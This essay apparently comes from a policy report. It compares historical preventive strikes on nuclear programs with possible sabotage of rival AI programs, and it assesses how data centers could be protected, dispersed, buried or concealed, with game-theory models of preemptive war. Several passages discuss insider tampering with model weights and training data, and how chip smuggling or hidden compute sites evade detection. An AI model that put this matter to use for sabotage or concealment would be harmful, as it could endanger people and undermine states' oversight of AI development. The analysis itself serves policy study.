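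Given what the Allies knew in 1942, the raids were a reasonable gamble. It made sense to risk ten or so men on skis to set back a bomb that might have won the war for Hitler. The attack on the ferry is harder to defend, since some British intelligence officers already suspected by early 1944 that Germany had no large program.

### Uranium, Heisenberg and the search for proof

The Allies also bought up uranium. In 1942 the United States acquired about 1,200 tons of rich ore from the Belgian Congo that a mining company had stored in New York. Two years later, the United States and Britain set up a joint body to control as much of the world's supply as they could. These efforts helped the American program but did little to stop Germany, which had seized a large Belgian stock in 1940 and controlled mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. The roughly 1,100 tons of ore that American troops recovered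 in Germany in April 1945 showed that German scientists had never been short of it.

In 1942 physicists working for the Allies proposed kidnapping Heisenberg. In December 1944 the American wartime intelligence service sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to hear him lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had instructions to shoot Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. Berg heard nothing to suggest that it was, and he did not shoot. If he had misunderstood a remark, he might have killed a man whose program posed no danger.

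By then the Allies already had much better evidence than a lecture could provide. In late 1943 the United States had created the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the advancing armies to learn how far Germany had got. In November 1944, a month before Berg went to Zurich, the team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not about to build one. Heisenberg had met with Speer almost two and a half years earlier.

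The Alsos team then dismantled the Haigerloch reactor. The Allies detained ten German scientists, including Heisenberg, in an English country house with hidden microphones to learn how close Germany had come to building an atomic bomb.

In the last major attack on Germany's nuclear program, on 15 March 1945, more than 600 American bombers struck a uranium plant at Oranienburg, north of Berlin. The aim was to keep the plant from the approaching army of the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Soviet teams still collected a great deal of uranium in Germany, and the Soviets later admitted that this uranium had saved their program at least a year.

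Germany's decision to keep its nuclear program small is the most useful part of this history for a government worried about a rival's AI program. The Allies identified a scarce material and found the plant that made it, but for years they could not find out whether Germany was seriously trying to build a bomb.

### The attacks Washington decided against

Some Americans wanted to stop the Soviet Union while the United States was still the only nuclear power. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were strictly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to build atomic weapons before that state became a threat. Others argued openly for preventive war, as Bertrand Russell did in Britain.

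President Truman never adopted the idea of preventive war. For much of this time the United States had few bombs and did not know where many of the Soviet sites were, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe. American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In September 1949, after the Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the Soviets to have one. In 1950, after his navy secretary called for preventive war, Truman publicly rejected it.

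US planning against China's nuclear program went much further, as Burr and Richelson (2001) show from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. According to a senior official, he liked to wonder aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" might destroy China's few nuclear facilities.

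In April 1963 the American military chiefs listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests, ranging from diplomacy to blockade, sabotage, bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In their covering memo, they called open force unrealistic because China might retaliate and might not keep to a treaty it signed under threat. They thought Soviet cooperation could decide whether bombing led to escalation or made China give in quickly.

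In July 1963, Kennedy therefore had his envoy ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would act against China's program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev refused to discuss it and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained.

Two months later, the son of Taiwan's leader proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether China would shoot down the planes carrying them. In December the U.S. military finished a plan for conventional air strikes, but it required so many flights that the Joint Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

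When Kennedy began looking for ways to stop China's nuclear program, nobody in the government had thoroughly analyzed how much a Chinese bomb would matter. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, finished the first draft of a study on this in June 1963 and a shorter version for wider circulation that October. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, and that China would probably stay cautious because it would be vulnerable to American nuclear weapons but unable to strike the United States. Kennedy probably never saw the study. In April 1964 Johnson completed another study, on attacking China's program directly. He estimated that an attack would gain "some time", perhaps four or five years. He thought China would then probably rebuild underground, with stronger air defenses, and might strike Taiwan or American bases in the region.

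Johnson also warned that the United States might not have found all the targets, and he was right to worry. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and wrongly identified a plant at Baotou as the source. The bomb China tested on 16 October 1964 used enriched uranium, which startled the Americans. They had misunderstood how the program worked, though they might still have bombed the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which they had photographed. The CIA's 1963 estimate, *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, had acknowledged substantial gaps in its information.

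By late summer 1964 Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's successor, faced an election and wanted no confrontation with China. Burr and Richelson's documents show that the episode was more than talk. Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed it as mere talk, though he had been interested in using force.

Robert Johnson's prediction held up fairly well. China did not use its bomb as cover for wars of conquest, and within eight years an American president visited Beijing. But sparing China's program also preserved what Johnson had identified as India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

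### Osirak and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was close to starting up. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate militarily. Supporters of preventive attacks have treated the raid as a model ever since. The political science blog Duck of Minerva, for example, quotes a claim that it halted Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions for good.

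Later evidence from Iraq contradicts that. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons program, while forcing it to use a slower and more difficult technical method. The program was very inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon. She concludes that a preventive attack can increase the long-term danger from the state attacked.

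Reiter adds in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. If so, the reactor Israel destroyed would have done little to help Iraq build a bomb.

Defenders of the raid can reply that Saddam had spoken privately of wanting nuclear weapons before 1981, so he might have started a weapons program anyway. The slower path also mattered, because Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and brought on a war with a much stronger coalition. But Israel could not have predicted that war when it bombed the reactor. Even the coalition's bombers missed much of the secret program, which international inspectors found and dismantled after Iraq's defeat.

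The clearest success was in Syria. In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor there that North Korea had helped build. Syria did not retaliate and, as far as anyone has shown, never rebuilt it. Israel did not acknowledge the attack for more than ten years, which let the Syrian government deny that it had lost anything and spared it pressure to respond. Syria also had only one reactor, depended on foreign help for it, and was fighting a civil war from 2011. A state with its own experts and industry would have had a better chance of rebuilding.

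### The strikes on Iran

Iran's program was much larger. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the campaign destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant in Iran except possibly a new one at Isfahan. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, had planned to visit that plant for the first time on the day the bombing began. They still have not seen it and do not know exactly where it is.

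The larger uncertainty is over Iran's enriched uranium, which inspectors have been unable to verify since June 2025. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons. That is enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriches it further, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Inspectors should normally check such material every month. Iran stopped cooperating after the attacks, then allowed visits to some undamaged sites. In February 2026 it told the UN nuclear agency that normal inspections were legally and practically impossible because of threats and attacks.

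On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. President Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. But NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair the bombed facilities. The first campaign may have helped cause the second, because the claim that Iran was rebuilding was harder to disprove without inspections.

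Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program vary. *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, June 2026) put it at three to five years. In November, Ephraim Asculai, who spent more than four decades at Israel's atomic energy commission, was less optimistic in Arutz Sheva's *The threat from Isfahan*. He was not sure the damage would hold Iran back for more than another two or three years, because it still has the people, the knowledge and most of the equipment it needs.

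Experts cited in Ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026) think Iran could make a bomb in less than a year. Ynet also reports that American intelligence believes the uranium at Isfahan is still accessible.

These estimates can all be roughly right, because they measure different things. Rebuilding an enrichment industry would take Iran years, while making one bomb from uranium it already has could take months. The same distinction explains part of the dispute over Stuxnet.

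Iran seems to be protecting what it has left. Eurasia Review's *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?*, an opinion piece, cites British analysts who found work under way at tunnel entrances near the bombed enrichment site at Fordow, and a BBC investigation that found construction at two major missile sites and 12 other bases. This is compatible with Grossi's statement, since Iran can strengthen its tunnels without repairing the plants. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes new alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, another nuclear site, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to bomb.

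The attackers also faced more retaliation than Israel did in 1981 or 2007. In 2025 Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. In 2026 it closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and the price of oil rose above $126 a barrel. Its drones also hit the Amazon data centers described earlier.

### What predicts an attack, and what predicts delay

Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The attacks include the Allied raids in World War II, the bombing of Osirak, Iraq's strikes on an Iranian reactor in the 1980s and the bombing of Iraq in 1991. The cases where governments only considered attacking are important because a study of completed attacks would leave out states that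 weighed the risks and decided not to attack.

They then tested statistically which conditions make a state more likely to attack or consider attacking. They expected the danger to be greatest where the two states had fought before, where the state seeking nuclear weapons was highly autocratic, and where the two had opposing foreign policies. They found that states are more likely to attack when they think the other side might use nuclear weapons or become aggressive in other ways. Contrary to earlier arguments, the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter states from attacking.

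This result is worrying for AI, since a government that believes superintelligence threatens its survival might also accept very serious consequences. But such attacks are rare, so a few cases can strongly affect the statistics. The results also don't show that retaliation never matters. In the 1960s, fear of Chinese retaliation was one of several arguments against an attack that never took place.

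Delay is harder to study, because nobody can observe how fast a program would have moved without an attack. Kreps and Fuhrmann's companion study, *Attacking the Atom*, examines whether bombing nuclear facilities affects the spread of nuclear weapons. The policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* argues that limited strikes may halt a program for a time, but that states with advanced nuclear capabilities may respond by intensifying their efforts. Strikes can also lead a state to continue its program in secret and give the attacker a false sense of security. The cases fit this pattern. Syria, which relied on foreign help, never rebuilt its reactor. Iraq turned to a secret program, and Iran kept the means to rebuild.

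### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Target | Means | Delay | Retaliation | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942–45 | Commandos, bombing, sinking of a ferry | May have prevented a working reactor; probably none for a bomb | Execution of captured soldiers | Ended with Germany's defeat |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | None; preventive war discussed | None | Invasion of Western Europe feared | First test in August 1949 |
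| China, 1963–64 | None; bombing and commando raids planned | Four or five years forecast | Attacks on Taiwan or US bases feared | First test in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Air strike | Disputed | No military response | Secret program, dismantled after the 1991 war |
| Syria, 2007 | Air strike | No known recovery | None | Civil war from 2011 |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Bombing and missiles | Two to five years to rebuild; perhaps under a year to a first bomb | Missiles, drones, closure of Hormuz | Inspectors shut out of bombed sites; uranium unverified |

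A delay of two years or more would exceed the 10 to 15 months the AI leader needed in the earlier example. But Iraq, Syria and Iran were much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. The United States decided against attacking the Soviet Union and China even before they had nuclear weapons. China now has hundreds of nuclear warheads, so attacking its AI program would be far more dangerous than the strikes Kennedy considered against its nuclear program.

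AI programs also recover differently from nuclear programs. A nuclear program needs a material that takes years to produce and that nobody can copy. Chips are the closest equivalent, so a halt in chip production resembles the loss of an enrichment plant. Model weights, like Iran's hidden uranium, can survive the destruction of the facility that produced them, but their owner can also copy them easily. Because the supply of new chips grows quickly, an AI program can replace its losses much sooner than Iran can replace centrifuges.

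It is also harder to know when to attack an AI program. Inspectors can calculate how many bombs a given amount of uranium would make, and a nuclear test leaves little doubt that a country has a bomb. There is no agreed number of chips, or single test, that shows when an AI program has become dangerous. The Allies spent years trying to stop a German bomb program that barely existed. A government could make the same mistake about a rival laboratory that publicly promises superintelligence but has no practical way to build it.

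An attack could make that mistake more likely the next time. Bombing Iran's nuclear program left inspectors unable to observe it. No inspectors watch China's AI laboratories, but outsiders learn a great deal from the papers and open-weight models these laboratories publish. After an attack, China would have strong reason to stop publishing. If it did, the United States would know much less about how far behind China was.

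## Can a threatened program protect or hide its computing power?

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* starts its argument for sabotage from the claim that AI infrastructure is expensive, exposed and slow to replace, so it is harder to defend than to attack. A threatened program can try to protect its infrastructure through security, spare capacity, dispersal, burial, air defense or concealment. Its owner can copy a model's weights in a day, but digging a bunker takes years, and the lead at stake may last only seven months.

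### Security against intruders and insiders

In 2024 RAND ranked protection for model weights on five levels, according to the attackers that each level should stop:

- Level 1: amateurs
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- Level 3: criminal gangs and insiders
- Level 4: routine operations by the most capable states
- Level 5: those states' top-priority operations

A rival's spies would surely give top priority to a program close to superintelligence, so the program would need Level 5 security. RAND thought reaching this level would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

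Strong protection may be achievable sooner for running finished models than for training new ones. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites for running finished models, with strict internal partitions and hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. RAND thinks developers could build them today with proven technology. Training is harder to seal off because researchers keep changing the code and inspecting the results.

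RAND designed its five security levels to prevent theft, but a saboteur doesn't need to steal anything. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a rival could use well-placed or extorted insiders to tamper with weights, training data or chip factories, and could also tamper with equipment before delivery. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that data centers depend on some components made in China. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), moving these supply chains to the United States would take years. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that all the new American AI data centers are exposed to Chinese spying.

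Security also slows research, though nobody has measured by how much. Vetting takes time, and researchers who can't see each other's work repeat each other's mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a large fraction of the staff of an American superintelligence project would have to be Chinese nationals. Excluding them all for security reasons would cause some of the delay that a saboteur would be trying to cause.

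### Spare capacity

The cheapest protection is to back up the model's parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a single drive, though resuming an unfinished training run requires a file several times larger. But each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal the model.

Spare chips cost far more. OpenAI's Stargate plan, at $500 billion for ten gigawatts of data centers, implies about $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips. Keeping chips idle also slows the program. If compute doubles every *T* months and the owner holds back a fraction *x* of it, the program reaches each level of compute later by

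*T* × log₂(1/(1 − *x*)) months.

If a program's computing power doubles every nine months, keeping a fifth of its chips idle delays it by 2.9 months, or about 40% of a seven-month lead. A cheaper option is to use the reserve chips to serve customers in peacetime and move them to research after an attack, as the defender does in the strike model.

Spare capacity helps a program recover from both hacking and bombing, but it can't make up for the loss of Taiwan's chip factories, which no data center owner can protect. Owners can stockpile chips, but newer chips soon outperform them.

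### Dispersal

Spreading chips over more sites forces an attacker to hit more targets. Clark's *Import AI 430* describes a RAND paper on preventive attacks that recommends dispersal, hardening and spare data centers, so that a strike on a few critical facilities could not halt work on AGI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Dispersal could push the number of targets well above the several dozen in the strike model.

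Spreading computing power across more sites requires more guards, staff and network connections, and each connection gives hackers another way in. Location also matters. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* warns that American plans for frontier data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia would put strategic assets in a volatile region. Iran has since attacked Amazon data centers in the region.

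Dispersal helps a training program only if distant sites can work on the same model. Usually each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites then exchange the changes they have calculated and average them, so the copies stay identical.

A company with its own optical fiber could carry the data needed to train one model at two sites. For a trillion-parameter model, each site might have to send the other two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, after every training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the link must carry 1.6 terabits per second, which is less than a modern fiber can carry. Distance adds little delay, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about five milliseconds.

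The sites can also exchange changes less often. In a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the link in the example would need only 3.2 gigabits per second. In the original experiment, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual and trained an equally good model, but the model was small. With larger models or more sites, the sites' copies of the model may diverge and learn less from the same amount of computation.

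In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on chips spread over three continents. It reported that the chips spent 83% of the time computing, and 96% when all of them were in the United States. By the formula above, losing 17% of a program's compute would delay it by about 2.4 months, and losing 4% by about two weeks.

Training runs over the ordinary internet are still far smaller than frontier runs. In early 2026, a project called Covenant trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in what its developers described as the largest run of its kind. Meta used roughly 80 times as much computation for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024.

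Large companies can link their sites much better. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 1,100 kilometers apart, to train models together. Companies rarely disclose how they divide a run between sites, so the largest run of this kind may not be public. But these examples suggest that a rich program can spread its training over a few large sites at modest cost. Spreading a frontier run over hundreds of small sites would be much harder.

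### Burial

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its program by burying it. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. They give no source for either figure.

The spending estimate is plausible, but it is little help in working out the cost of burial. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a five-gigawatt data center would cost $250 billion above ground. Most of that would go on chips and other equipment that the owner needs anyway. A government would need a separate estimate for excavation and cooling to judge whether it could afford burial.

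Comparable projects give some support to the estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as building on the surface. The United States began excavating its Cheyenne Mountain command center, which covers about five acres, in 1961 and had it fully working in 1966. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site at Abilene, Texas, has about 90 acres of floor space, and its builders planned to finish it in roughly two years. An underground version would therefore take six to ten years, which doesn't seem excessive for a cavern 18 times the size of Cheyenne Mountain's. But crews could dig faster with modern machines or at several places at once, and denser racks of chips would need less space.

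An existing mine could save even more time. In 2017 a Norwegian company opened a data center in a former mine at Lefdal. The site has about 30 acres of potential floor space and uses cold fjord water for cooling. A country with several such mines might hide a substantial program underground without waiting a decade, if it could supply enough power.

Cooling is a serious problem for an underground data center because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. To remove one gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 10°C, the owner must pump about 24 cubic meters of water per second, the flow of a small river. The pipes and power lines must reach the surface, where an attacker can hit them without touching the chips. The owner could then replace the pipes and lines and restart, which might take months but is better than losing the chips.

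Burying a data center protects it from drones and most conventional missiles, but even a deep site may not be safe. In June 2025, the United States bombed Iran's enrichment site at Fordow, which was built inside a mountain. Burial also doesn't protect against hackers or insiders, and Hendrycks and colleagues add that a rival could sabotage the site during its long construction.

They also warn that enlarging an underground site tenfold would be prohibitively difficult. Meanwhile, sales of AI computing power would grow about 40-fold in four years if they kept doubling every nine months. The owner could install newer chips, but the site's power and cooling would still limit its share of the country's compute.

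### Air defense

Air defense protects existing sites without slowing research. In 2023 Ukraine used American Patriot interceptors to shoot down Russian Kinzhal missiles, which Russia calls hypersonic (faster than five times the speed of sound). Hendrycks and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that data centers above ground cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles, though missiles that maneuver more are harder to stop.

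Air defenses might have to stop every missile, because even a few may be enough to ruin a data center. If an interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a missile and an attacker fires ten, the chance of stopping all ten is only 11%. Two independent shots at each missile raise that chance to 66%, but use twice as many interceptors. A Patriot battery with its missiles costs about $1 billion, so protecting 40 sites with one each would cost about $40 billion. That is affordable compared with the price of the chips, but armies also need these batteries elsewhere, and factories make them slowly. Air defense is more promising against slow drones like those that hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

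### Concealment

Large data centers are hard to hide from a rival that might attack them with missiles. A one-gigawatt site uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. It needs heavy power lines or its own generators, and its cooling equipment gives off heat that satellites can detect with infrared sensors. Its construction is visible from space for months. Epoch AI already estimates the power use of large data centers from building permits and satellite images of cooling equipment.

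An owner could hide the same chips in a hundred ten-megawatt sites, each about as conspicuous as a medium-sized factory. Existing industrial buildings would hide the construction, and nearby factories would help disguise the heat. But training one model across the sites would require fast links between them, and hundreds of electricians, drivers and engineers would learn where the sites were.

Chip purchases could also reveal a hidden program, but the evidence is imprecise. Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China ranges from the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so those chips would draw between 0.4 and 2.4 gigawatts. The chips that outsiders can't account for would therefore be enough to fill one or two of today's largest data centers. A secret program with that many chips would still have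 little computing power compared with the leading American companies.

China could probably hide computing sites more easily than the United States, where local permits, utility filings and statements to investors reveal much of what companies build. But hiding sites makes it harder for a state to reassure its rival. The Allies took the lack of evidence for a large German atomic bomb program as a possible sign of good concealment, and a government could make the same mistake about a rival's AI program.

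### Does protection make an attack less likely?

Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse, harden and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed. He thinks Hendrycks and colleagues misread the Cold War when they compare MAIM to mutual assured destruction. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless. Under MAIM, each side would have to keep its program exposed and expect the other to attack it. He would add formal promises not to attack the other side's AI progress, but he thinks there is too little trust for promises alone to work.

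Hendrycks and colleagues propose understandings against fortifying large data centers, similar to the limits on missile defense in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might strike first and expect to survive the weakened retaliation, which would give its rival a reason to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis. In the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses to two sites each, which they later cut to one. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even rumors of fortified data centers could make a rival fear that a country was rushing to gain dominance.

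AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends threats of sabotage as self-defense and argues that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. On this view, a state that shields the computing power behind such a bid is protecting an attack in progress. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead put large data centers in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would spare cities. That would reduce deaths but might also make an attack more tempting.

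The analogy to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is incomplete, because the superpowers did not treat all protection as dangerous. Submarines and hardened silos made their missiles harder to destroy in a first strike, and the treaty let each side defend some of its silos. A protected data center would be like one of these silos if it only kept a country from falling behind after an attack, but more like a missile shield if the AI inside could soon make the rival's weapons useless.

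Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no one could suddenly dominate from a single protected site. If he is right, rivals have little reason to fear a hardened program. But if AI can improve itself as quickly as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, hardening would remove a rival's last chance to intervene. Mazarr concedes that leaders will act on what they believe about this, even if they are wrong.

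### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller make the fullest case for resilience. Besides the more resilient AI ecosystem described earlier, they want the United States to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and to keep as many options open as possible for afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a country that could "ride out" an attack did not have to respond at once. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller compares the AI race with the nuclear rivalry, which changed between the 1950s, when both sides feared a disarming surprise attack, and the late 1960s, when their weapons could survive one. Crises then became less intense because leaders had more choices. Frelinger adds that "time is an asset", since a government that can survive a mistake has less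 need to act on uncertain warnings. If an AI program could ride out an attack, losing one data center or learning that a rival had moved ahead would not force an immediate decision about war.

The proposal's costs are uncertain. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique, disputes Frelinger and Mueller's description of the strategy as relatively cheap. Extra sites, hardening, new agencies and protection for staff could be expensive and divert engineers from research. The critic also warns that Beijing might see these measures as preparation for a breakout, and that self-improving AI could pull so far ahead that a country which survived the transition would still be powerless.

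The nuclear comparison also depends on enough time. The superpowers took more than a decade to build forces that could survive a first strike. A government that started to bury and disperse its AI program today would still have most of its chips at exposed sites for years, far longer than the present American lead.

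## Would followers strike first out of fear of being disabled?

Moving an AI program underground or spreading it across many sites takes years, so a follower that expects an attack within months may consider attacking first. Political scientists have long studied this kind of decision, mostly to explain why countries start wars with rivals that are growing stronger.

### Why fast shifts in power break bargains

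War wastes lives and money, so two states that know each other's strength should usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In a 1995 paper, the political scientist James Fearon examined why states sometimes fight anyway, and Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies that question to superintelligence. In Delaney's example, Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville, so Weakville could hand over 80% of the disputed prize instead of fighting. Suppose each side would also lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize in a war. Strongland then expects 70% from fighting and Weakville expects 10%. Any deal that gives Strongland between 70% and 90% leaves both better off than a war.

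One of Fearon's two main reasons why such deals fail is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and an incentive to exaggerate both. Delaney argues that AI makes this worse because outsiders can estimate a data center's capacity from satellite images but can't see which algorithms it runs. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead. More openness would probably help, though a follower that learned how far behind it was might become more frightened.

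The other reason is the *commitment problem*. A deal lasts only if both sides will still have a reason to keep it later. A side that is quickly growing stronger can promise to leave the other alone, but it could soon break that promise with little penalty. The weaker side can foresee this, so it may choose a costly war on good terms today over a peaceful settlement on bad terms tomorrow, as Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* describes. Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in 2006 that a shift in power can cause a war even if both sides have complete information.

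Superintelligence could be an extreme case, because a state that dominates all others has nobody left to hold it to its promises. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The gains from domination might be so large that an aggressive government would pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to stop. Even a sincere government might change its mind once it had that much power, or lose office to people who never made the promise. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

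A follower can tolerate some leads. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's, even if the United States reaches superintelligence a week earlier. But the leader could turn a tolerable gap into a dangerous one by disabling the follower's program. A follower that expects to be disabled therefore has more to fear than one that expects only to finish second.

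### A worked example

Suppose a follower rates its possible futures from 0, complete domination by the leader, to 1, everything it wants. Fighting now is worth 0.4 minus a cost of 0.2, or 0.2. Waiting is worth 0.5 if the follower's program stays safe, but only 0.05 if the leader disables it. If *p* is the chance that the leader disables the program, waiting is worth

0.5 × (1 − *p*) + 0.05 × *p* = 0.5 − 0.45*p*.

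The follower prefers to strike when this is less than 0.2, which happens when *p* is above 0.3/0.45, or about 67%. If the leader protects its data centers well enough to lower the 0.4 to 0.3, fighting is worth only 0.1 and the threshold rises to about 89%.

Other changes also move the threshold:

| Situation | Strike now | Wait, program safe | Wait, program disabled | Follower strikes if *p* exceeds |
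|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Leader hardens its program | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 89% |
| Follower hardens its program | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Leader shares the benefits of its AI | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Follower is only half convinced that AGI brings dominance | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.225 | Never strikes |
| Follower has a cheap covert attack | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 56% |

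A follower that hardens its own program loses less in an attack, and the attack is less likely to work, which lowers *p*. If hardening raised the value of a disabled program to 0.2, the follower would never gain by striking first.

Hardening by the leader can backfire. In the RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the AGI Rideout strategy, notes that a state can't make itself as safe as possible and also stay exposed to reassure its rival. If the follower saw the leader's new bunkers as preparation for an attack and raised its estimate of *p* from 60% to 90%, it would strike even with the threshold at 89%.

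Assurances work by lowering *p*. Suppose the follower thinks the leader is 90% likely to attack and that an attack would succeed 80% of the time, so *p* is 72%. If the leader's assurances lower the follower's estimate of the chance of attack to 80%, *p* falls to 64% and the follower waits. Patell and Guest likewise argue that reassurance only has to keep adversaries below the point at which they would start a war. Besides promises, they suggest looking for *foreclosure guarantees*, steps after which the leader would find it difficult or impossible to crush its rivals. Many of the stronger guarantees depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

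Doubt about whether AGI would bring dominance has an even larger effect. Suppose that losing its program would leave the follower with 0.4 if AGI did not bring dominance. A follower that thought AGI equally likely to bring dominance or not would then value losing its program at 0.225. That is more than the 0.2 it gets from fighting, so it would wait even if it were certain that the leader would attack. With the other values fixed, a follower less than 57% sure that AGI would bring dominance would wait no matter how likely an attack was.

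In practice, according to Patell and Guest, adversaries may be unsure whether AI can bring dominance at all, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether the United States would use that dominance against them. A follower that gave each of these a 60% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, would see only about a 22% chance that all three were. It might also expect American dominance to be temporary, and so hope to catch up later.

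### When each side fears the other's fear

A state may also strike because it thinks its rival is about to. Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American thinking about nuclear strategy, called this the *reciprocal fear of surprise attack*. Each side knows the other fears an attack, which gives it another reason to fear one itself.

In the example, suppose the follower sees a 50% chance that the leader will disable its program for the leader's own reasons. That is below the threshold, so the follower would wait. But suppose it also sees a 40% chance that the leader, if it has no such plan, will mistake the follower's precautions for an imminent attack and strike first. If those strikes would succeed, *p* rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%, and the follower prefers to attack. The leader can make the same calculation about the follower.

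A war that starts this way is preemptive. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that states in this position don't want a war but feel they have no choice, whereas states that launch a preventive war do want one in the short term.

An advantage to striking first makes peace harder to keep even when nobody panics. In the Strongland example, suppose that attacking first would raise either side's chance of winning by five percentage points. Strongland would then reject any deal worth less than 75%, and Weakville would refuse to give up more than 85%. The range of deals acceptable to both would shrink from 20 points to ten, and it would vanish if the advantage were ten points. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* says that advantages that large are rare, but a narrower range still makes wars with other causes more likely.

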